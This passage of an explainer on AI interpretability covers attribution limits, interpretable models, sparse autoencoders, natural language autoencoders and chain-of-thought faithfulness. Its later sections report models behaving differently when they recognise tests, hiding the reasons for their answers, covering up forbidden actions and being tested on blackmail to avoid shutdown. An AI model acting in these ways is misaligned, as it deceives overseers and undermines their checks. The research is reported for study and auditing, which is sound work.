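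However, the users did not choose between methods on this basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of their answers about how to resolve the conflicts they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could save users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement is a poor substitute for checking either explanation against the model.

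### What attributions cannot reveal

People often use Shapley values to predict what would happen if an input changed, but this can mislead them. A hypothetical lender's model scores applicants only on how many years they have spent in their job. An applicant with three years scores 70, which is also the average score. The Shapley value for years in the job is the applicant's score minus the average, which is 0, so the applicant might conclude that staying longer would make no difference. But the value would be 0 whether another year would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

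Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem extends to every method that satisfies two conditions. First, the shares must add up to the difference between the output and the reference. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, each input's share must depend only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

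Suppose a user has some rule for deciding, from the shares alone, whether a model's score would rise or fall if an input increased. Let a be the rule's chance of being right about a rising model and b its chance of being right about a falling one, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

a + b ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and no rule can guarantee a better result. The proof constructs two models that receive identical shares, although the output of one rises around the applicant and the output of the other falls.

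The theorem applies when inputs can vary continuously and the type of model is flexible enough to include the models used in the proof, as most neural networks are. Our loan formula is much too simple to qualify. The theorem also covers only the worst case, and real training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and explained 20 cases for each network. They compared the explanations with how the network's output changed when they moved an input up and down by as much as a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on pictures.

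Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example of such an inference in medical research. A study of clinical trials concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the Shapley values could not guarantee this conclusion, which may still be correct.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model many times to answer it. To see whether another year in her job would help, the applicant needs the lender to run her details again with one more year. This is easy for a single input, but the number of runs grows quickly for combinations of inputs.

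*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds that attributing a model's output to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if some inputs are correlated, and recommends attributing it to groups of inputs instead. With groups, we can state exactly the effect of debt and a short job history in our loan model. Debt lowers the score by 10 points, a short job history lowers it by 5, and having both lowers it by another 15, which nobody has to split between the two.

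### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin thinks better methods will not solve the problem. If an explanation matched a model on every input, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. If the lender does need the model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. When an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

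The argument works best against explanations that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual is a much smaller claim. It is true that our applicant would have scored 75 with less debt, but this tells her almost nothing about other applicants. So a statement can be faithful to the model without replacing it, as long as it covers only one case and someone has checked it by running the model.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well while relying on different information from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them and claimed that the tool depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the simple model could have used race as a stand-in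 for them. COMPAS may still treat groups differently in practice, but this method could not show how it calculates its scores.

An explanation also gives people another program to check. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. If each has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, about 73% of completed forms will contain at least one. A defendant could much more easily check a model that uses two or three facts. A judge could also see what such a model leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

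### Simple models that predict equally well

Rudin's alternative would be costly if simple models made many more mistakes, but she calls this trade-off a myth for data in which each input already means something, such as age or income. Her best-known example is a model with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for

- men aged 18 to 20,
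- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. This comparison provides little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it might be quite easy to understand if its owner published it. But it shows that courts could have had similar accuracy without using a secret model.

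A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it prevents mistakes in at least 1% of cases. The search is difficult because the number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without trying them. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

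In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked researchers to build an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted a model designed to be interpretable, and she reports that it was as accurate as the opaque ones.

Rudin has a tentative explanation for results like these. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if this collection, which statisticians call the Rashomon set, is large and varied enough, it probably includes a simple model. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand without losing accuracy. It is less reassuring for a loan applicant, because two equally accurate models may give different decisions on her application. A clear account of why one model rejected her therefore does not show that a sensible lender had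 to reject her.

A simple model can also reveal problems in the data. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody had spotted. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few for pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and doctors could see the curve for asthma and correct it.

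LIME or SHAP might also have revealed the asthma pattern if somebody had checked the explanations for enough patients with asthma. Rudin accepts that post hoc explanations can catch some such errors. She describes a network that read chest X-rays partly by detecting the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine, and says that even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed this. The advantage of Caruana's model is that doctors can inspect every curve without guessing where the problem is.

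Rudin suggests that companies should not be allowed to use an opaque model for some important decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require them to report how well an interpretable model performs. Either policy would require someone to try building an interpretable model, which takes time and skill. Companies also have little reason to build one voluntarily, since it is hard to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy.

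### Making image networks use named concepts

Simple rules do not work for pictures, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. One alternative is a concept bottleneck. A network that identifies birds, for example, first estimates whether a picture contains features that people can name, such as yellow legs or blue wings, and then identifies the bird from those estimates alone. A user can see which features led to the answer and check them against the picture.

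Experts usually choose the concepts in advance and may miss some that matter. *Concept frustration* (2026) notes that a concept bottleneck can lose accuracy when the task depends on concepts that nobody has named. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the concepts from an opaque network that had already learned the task. A second network separated the first network's activations into features, and a language model looked at pictures that strongly activated each feature and gave it a name. The language model then marked which of about 1,000 pictures contained each concept. Finally, the researchers trained a new layer to recognise the concepts and a simple weighted sum to turn them into an answer.

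| Task | Opaque network | About five concepts per decision | Average for limits of 5 to 30 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 species of birds | 76.67% | 73.70% | 74.18% |
| Seven kinds of skin lesion | 79.37% | 72.75% | 75.51% |
| 1,000 kinds of object | 76.15% | 72.18% | 73.64% |

This was better than earlier concept bottlenecks, but every figure is below the opaque network's. The loss on skin lesions is about 100 extra mistakes in the 1,500 test pictures. De Santis acknowledges in MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* that opaque models still perform better. Rudin was more optimistic about pictures in 2018. She cited networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples and were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from.

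A doctor might accept some loss of accuracy to be able to catch mistakes. In one example, the model wrongly diagnosed a common skin cancer because it detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" in the picture. When the researchers set that concept to zero, the model gave the correct diagnosis. A dermatologist who saw no such nests would know to dispute that concept.

But the concept names can be misleading. In a problem known as leakage, the network's concept estimates carry extra information that the final step uses. De Santis and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the concepts in an earlier system with random words. The system still identified birds almost as accurately as an opaque network, using only one or two "concepts" per decision. It had learned each concept only from pictures of certain species, so it could treat the word as a code for the species. Limiting the number of concepts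 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. The step that detects the concepts is still opaque, so a user can see that the model found yellow legs but not how it found them.

Developers can also put concepts inside an existing system. MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department describes a module called CW-Net that sits in the middle of a self-driving car's planning network. Unlike a post hoc explanation, the module's concepts help cause the car's decisions, because those decisions pass through it.

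### Language models with almost no connections

Understandable language models are even harder to build, because nobody can list all the concepts they need. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried removing connections instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict computer code, and removed connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left, so each unit had few connections to trace.

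They then gave the models 20 simple tasks and removed as many parts as possible without making the model fail. What remained for each task, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. One task was to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. The circuit has only 12 parts and nine connections:

1. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, and another records whether it is single or double.
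2. When the text is about to end, a later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type.
3. The model then predicts a closing mark of that type.

To test whether a circuit was responsible for a task, Gao and colleagues held every other part of the model at its average activation, and the model still performed well. When they disabled only the circuit, the model performed badly. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect, because it does not show that they have correctly described what a part does.

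Their study of another circuit gave stronger evidence. The circuit tracks whether one list is inside another by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that in a very long list the signal should become too weak, causing the model to close the list incorrectly. When they tested this, the model made that mistake, and so did similarly capable ordinary models. The researchers had used their explanation to predict a failure that nobody had observed, which is much harder than giving a plausible reason for something the model has already done.

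Sparse models are easier to understand, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models with the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team studied three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day to understand. Harder tasks produced messier circuits, in which single parts had several functions.

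Later work suggests that the approach works for more than a few chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, together with a way to translate activations between the two. They found the unit in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark.

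## How much of a large language model can be read from the inside?

Gao and colleagues could trace circuits easily because they had trained models with almost no connections. The ordinary language models in commercial products have far more connections between units, so researchers have also looked for ways to read those. Reading ordinary models is the main work of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour from its internal parts. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of thousands of activations, and the model uses the last list to predict the next token.

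### Why one unit can respond to unrelated things

Early researchers studied single units, or neurons. Some were easy to interpret, such as the car detector that Olah and his collaborators found, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

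The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has units, so it stores each concept as a pattern across several units and lets the patterns overlap. Here is an invented network with two units and three concepts:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Front of a car | 1 | 0 |
| Cat's face | 1 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who studied only unit 1 would find that it responds to both cars and cats, which have no obvious connection. The network can still tell them apart because each concept has its own pair of numbers. It has trouble only when concepts occur together. A car parked under a tree would give 1 and 1, the same as a cat. A large network can tolerate this because most concepts are absent from most inputs.

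### Separating activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. Any autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it into a restricted form. In this case, it has to rebuild each list of activations from a few patterns in a large dictionary:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the f's are zero for any one token. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises a sum such as

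reconstruction error + λ × number of features used

which resembles the trade-off CORELS makes between mistakes and rules. In the example above, the autoencoder could rebuild 1 and 1 perfectly from the cat feature alone, or from the car and tree features together. It picks the cat because that takes one feature instead of two. This is usually a good guess, but it is wrong about the parked car.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model has to read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and work out what they share. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this can be difficult and that the dictionary can have gaps in unpredictable places.

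Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then gave them a lower priority. It explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from a model using its features also went badly. Researchers kept reducing the reconstruction error, but nobody could say how small it had to be for the features to be useful. The team still thinks autoencoders are good at finding things nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model has learned any facts about a person. When researchers already know what to look for, the team recommends collecting examples of it instead.

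### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A list of active features does not show which ones led to the answer. An attribution graph estimates this for a single answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They worked roughly like this:

1. They trained a set of features to stand in for the model's units and produce nearly the same results.
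2. They ran a prompt and recorded which features were active.
3. They estimated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They dropped the weak contributions and grouped features with similar meanings.
5. They altered some of the features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the graph predicted.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would have made no difference if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both routes.

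A saliency map could only have highlighted the word "Dallas", whereas the graph adds a step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The California test shows that this step mattered. But the graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs are also hard to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the output of both tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret carefully.

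### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that produces ordinary sentences. A natural language autoencoder also squeezes activations into a restricted form and rebuilds them, but the restricted form is a short text instead of a few features. It consists of two copies of the model under study:

- The verbalizer receives a list of activations, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of them.
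- The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to work out the original activations.

Nobody knows what a correct description of an activation would be, so researchers cannot train the verbalizer on correct answers. They can measure how much the reconstructor recovers from its text. If h is the original list and ĥ the reconstructed one, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

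where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert the loss into the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average list over many texts. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the share explained is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70.

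Training has two stages. At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because the model it was copied from had never been given its own activations as input in place of a word. In the first stage, the researchers cut off many texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each one up to the cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activations at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summary. This stage brought the share explained to about 0.3 to 0.4.

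In the second stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions and receives a higher reward for a more accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The share explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. It grew roughly with the logarithm of training steps, so each gain of the same size took several times as much training as the one before.

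### What the reconstruction score measures

A share of 0.7 means that the text carries a lot of information about the activations in a form the reconstructor can use. It does not mean that 70% of the sentences are true, or that they cover 70% of what the model was doing. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score went up.

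To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers reworded them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalizer could also score well by copying the text the model had read, and it does sometimes quote whole sentences. It cannot copy everything, because descriptions must be under 500 tokens and some training texts were longer.

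The researchers also tested whether the descriptions became more informative, in cases where they knew some of what the activations should contain. Results on five tests improved as the reconstruction score rose, although one result for Claude Opus 4.6 went only from 83% to 86%. The Opus autoencoder had a lower reconstruction score than those for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. A rising reconstruction score therefore seems to show that an autoencoder is improving, but the score is a poor way to compare autoencoders for different models.

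This is a stricter test than most explanations have to pass. A loan officer can satisfy an applicant with a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, but a plausible sentence that has nothing to do with the activations earns no reward. A false sentence can still earn some, however, if it contains information about the activations.

### Changing a rhyme by editing the explanation

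Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." They wanted to know whether the model had settled on "rabbit" before it started the second line. The descriptions of its activations at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

A description might mention a rabbit simply because carrots and rabbits go together. The researchers therefore edited the description and used it to change the model:

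1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran both the original and the edited description through the reconstructor.
3. They subtracted one result from the other, which left Δ, the change in activations that corresponds to the edit.
4. They added this change to the model's real activations at the line break and let it finish the poem.

If h is the original list of activations, the new list is

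h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse."

The edit worked about half the time, and some of the successful lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The other edits may have failed because the plan was spread over several tokens or mattered more in another layer, or because the reconstructor lost part of it. The result shows that the description captured something that influences the rhyme, but not that the rest of the description was correct.

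The edited text contains the word "mouse", so a simpler explanation is that the change just made the model more likely to write that word, whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus for an odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations and applied the difference as before. The model gave odd numbers more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence that the description had captured a reason for the answer, because the edit didn't mention an odd answer.

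### Replies in Russian

Natural language autoencoders are most useful when researchers have no idea what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a distressed user who mentioned vodka received a reply in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the autoencoder's descriptions had referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

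The researchers looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the right language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned the others. The model seemed to treat the user as someone whose first language was not English, on very little evidence. This suggested a fault in the training data. If somebody had translated the users' messages into English but left the replies in the original language, the model would have learned to guess the user's "real" language from small clues. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

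Here the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model, which anyone with the data could check. That supports the descriptions much more strongly than the fact that they sound right. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the replies.

The researchers combined several tools to study another case, in which they gave Opus a sum with the answer 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active, but a feature for numbers ending in 91 had more influence on the answer. A researcher who looked only at the first feature might have concluded that the model was relying on the calculator.

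### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description for the carrot poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They found a substantial rate of false claims, which stayed about the same throughout training even as the reconstruction score rose.

The training method may explain this. In one test, the model read a passage about Korean historical records, and the description claimed that the passage mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. It did not, but the title still points the reconstructor towards activations related to Korean history, which is the right area. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, the reconstruction worsened most if the claim was true, less if it was false but on a related subject, and least if it was false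 and about something else. These were average effects, and individual results varied too much to identify a particular false claim this way.

The researchers found that claims about the general subject of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true than those that appeared once. They read the descriptions for themes and check anything important by another method.

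But they could establish these rules only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself. Claims about what the model was working out are more interesting, but there is nothing to check them against. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in invented situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model that recognises the test may behave better. According to Anthropic, descriptions indicated that Opus suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in 16% of tests of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, though its output never mentioned this in the destructive-action tests. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

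Nobody can directly check whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the figures changed as expected. When they rewrote test questions to sound more like messages from real users, the descriptions mentioned tests less often or equally often. When they altered the activations to make the model more or less likely to suspect a test, the figures rose and fell accordingly. These results support comparisons between tests, but they don't show that the 26% figure is correct.

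The method can also miss things. In the blackmail test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions revealed this less often than reading its answers would have. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from answers thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. If the descriptions leave something out, an auditor therefore cannot conclude that the model ignored it.

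### Words a model has not written

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues), which describes the Jacobian lens, a less compute-intensive way to get words out of activations. A Jacobian is a table of gradients like those behind saliency maps, but for many inputs and outputs at once. The lens has one fixed table per layer, which records how small changes to that layer's activations would affect the words the model goes on to write, averaged over many positions in many texts. Multiplying a list of activations by the table produces a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and the highest-scoring words are the ones the model is most disposed to use.

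*别睡了，Anthropic今天凌晨发的东西，可能是AGI竞赛的分水岭* (Max, 2026), a Chinese press account of the work, describes several of the experiments. In one, Claude had to think of a sport before naming it, and the lens showed "soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby" and changed nothing else, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In another, Claude copied out a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2 without writing down the calculation. The lens showed "nine" and then, a few layers later, "seven", although the copied sentence contained no arithmetic.

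The lens can only produce single words, so it could show "Texas" but not what role Texas played in the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that its results are also noisy because some positions in the texts have very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate table for each and mostly ignores the clusters that give poor results. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

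A more basic limit is that the lens is designed to detect what the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues believe this is a small part of the model's activity, and that much more of it is automatic processing. They compare the two to conscious and unconscious thought in people. If the comparison holds, the lens might miss an influence on a language model like the one the position of the stockings had on the shoppers.

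### A return to single neurons

In 2026 several groups went back to studying single neurons and found them much easier to understand than researchers had assumed. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026) found that tracing an answer through neurons required no more parts than tracing it through the features of a sparse autoencoder. Researchers could then skip the autoencoder, a second network that introduces reconstruction errors.

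Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, suggest that earlier researchers should have looked at what a neuron contributes rather than what activates it. One neuron in an open model was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it made the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They used the Jacobian lens to interpret what neurons contribute, so their result partly depends on the lens, though they also tested their ideas by switching neurons off.

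Neurons also looked confusing because they are often weakly active for no important purpose. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in an open language model each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. When they considered only the strong activations, most neurons had a single main role. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. That test is fairly easy, since someone who described a Colorado neuron as responding to American states would do well on random text and fail only on passages about other states, such as Texas or Ohio. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations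 with ones predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such predictions could have repaired.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames weak tools and flaws in the network's design. Almost no neurons in its last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret after ordinary design improvements that kept the size and training data the same. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and Tigges and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, accept that some neurons in language models do have several roles.

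Neurons have practical uses too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the information instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked these models questions might have thought the information was gone.

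Understanding every neuron would not be enough to explain a language model's answer, because the answer can depend on thousands of them. Even in our loan formula, the unit that takes off 15 points is clear, but we also needed the other terms to explain a refusal. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong.

### Why two laboratories changed course

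Google DeepMind's team originally hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, recovering the whole algorithm from the weights. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up this aim to work on problems where partial understanding could help soon. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reported that Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had concluded that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

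Google DeepMind listed several obstacles, including superposition. Another was that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so the disabled part looks less important than it was. Models also now work through long tasks in which they use tools and respond to the results, all of which a complete account would have to cover. Models built to be understandable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete, which fits the large amount of computing that Gao and colleagues' sparse models require.

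The team's favourite example of a partial success involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's tests found no misbehaviour, which turned out to be because the model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on a single pair of prompts to find a pattern associated with being tested. When they subtracted this pattern, the model misbehaved in about 8% of tests. The researchers had only a very incomplete idea of how the model worked, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction.

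Anthropic changed its priorities for a different reason. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to explain networks in full, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He attributed the change more to urgency than to failure. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss more. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

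The work on neurons weakens one of Google DeepMind's objections. If superposition is less common than researchers thought, they may not need to untangle a network before studying it. The other obstacles remain, and a task can still involve hundreds of steps even when a neuron's role is clear. Google DeepMind says that complete reverse-engineering might succeed with more time and investment. Amodei's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 does not depend on complete reverse-engineering, since a tool can detect a problem without explaining the whole network.

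### Auditors, doctors and applicants

These tools already help a specialist who has a copy of the model and time to investigate. She can get ideas from descriptions of its activations, then test those ideas with an attribution graph, a search of the training data or a change to the activations. She may lose time on false leads, but her tests can catch them. Her job is still hard. In a test on a model with a planted fault, Anthropic found that an AI auditor identified the underlying cause 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one.

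Suppose our lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each applicant's whole file, and it also refuses our applicant. A description of the model's activations just before the decision mentions a borrower born abroad with an unstable job. An auditor would want to know whether the birthplace influenced the decision or the model had only registered it, as Opus registered the 492 from the calculator. She could change the birthplace in the file and run the model again, alter the activations directly, and repeat both tests on hundreds of other applicants.

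If the lender simply copied the description into its refusal letter, our applicant could do none of this. She could correct a mistake about her own circumstances, such as a wrong birthplace, but she could not tell whether the model had used the facts in the letter or had based its decision on one the letter left out.

If a language model suggests pneumonia and a description of its activations mentions a heavy smoker, a doctor can check the patient's notes. If the patient has never smoked, the doctor has no quick way to tell whether the model misread the case or the description is false. A hospital that uses a model through a company's website usually cannot see the model's activations. Describing them also takes a lot of computing, because a natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each token it examines. At 300 tokens each, describing a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000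 tokens, about the length of two or three novels.

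## Can a language model be asked for its own reasons?

A doctor or loan applicant who cannot see a model's activations can still ask it why it gave an answer. Language models reply fluently to such questions, and many also write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can test both kinds of explanation by controlling what causes the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions that cause.

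### Reasoning written before the answer, and explanations requested afterwards

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes before its answer, so it can affect the answer, whereas an explanation that a user requests afterwards cannot. Suppose our lender's language model writes that the applicant has high debt and a new job, then refuses her. An engineer can delete the statement about her job, let the model continue and see whether it still refuses. Deleting part of an explanation written after the refusal wouldn't test whether that part affected the decision, because the model had already refused her.

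A chain of thought can still be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways this can happen. The model may reach its answer first and then write a justification for it. The text may help the model compute something without recording what it computes. Or the text may carry information in a code that readers don't notice.

A language model's explanation of an answer it has already given could in principle be faithful, because the model can draw on its activations from earlier in the conversation as well as on the text. Experiments can test whether it does draw on them.

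### Planting a hint

The standard test of a chain of thought has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that favours a different option, such as a remark that a professor would choose it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Count how often the model mentions the cue in these cases.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's study of stockings, but the experimenter can put the same question to the same model without the cue, which nobody could do with a shopper. The method is imperfect because models usually choose their words partly at random and may switch answers by chance. If a perfectly faithful model switched on 100 questions, but would have switched on 20 of them without the cue, it would mention the cue as its reason in only 80 cases, and the test would wrongly count the other 20 against it.

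Turpin and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models in such studies generally rationalised their answers instead of mentioning what had biased them. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering. When Anthropic tested such models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), the models still acknowledged the hints they had used in only a minority of their chains of thought.

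*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer, which often includes its own short explanation. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced a model whose weights are public.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

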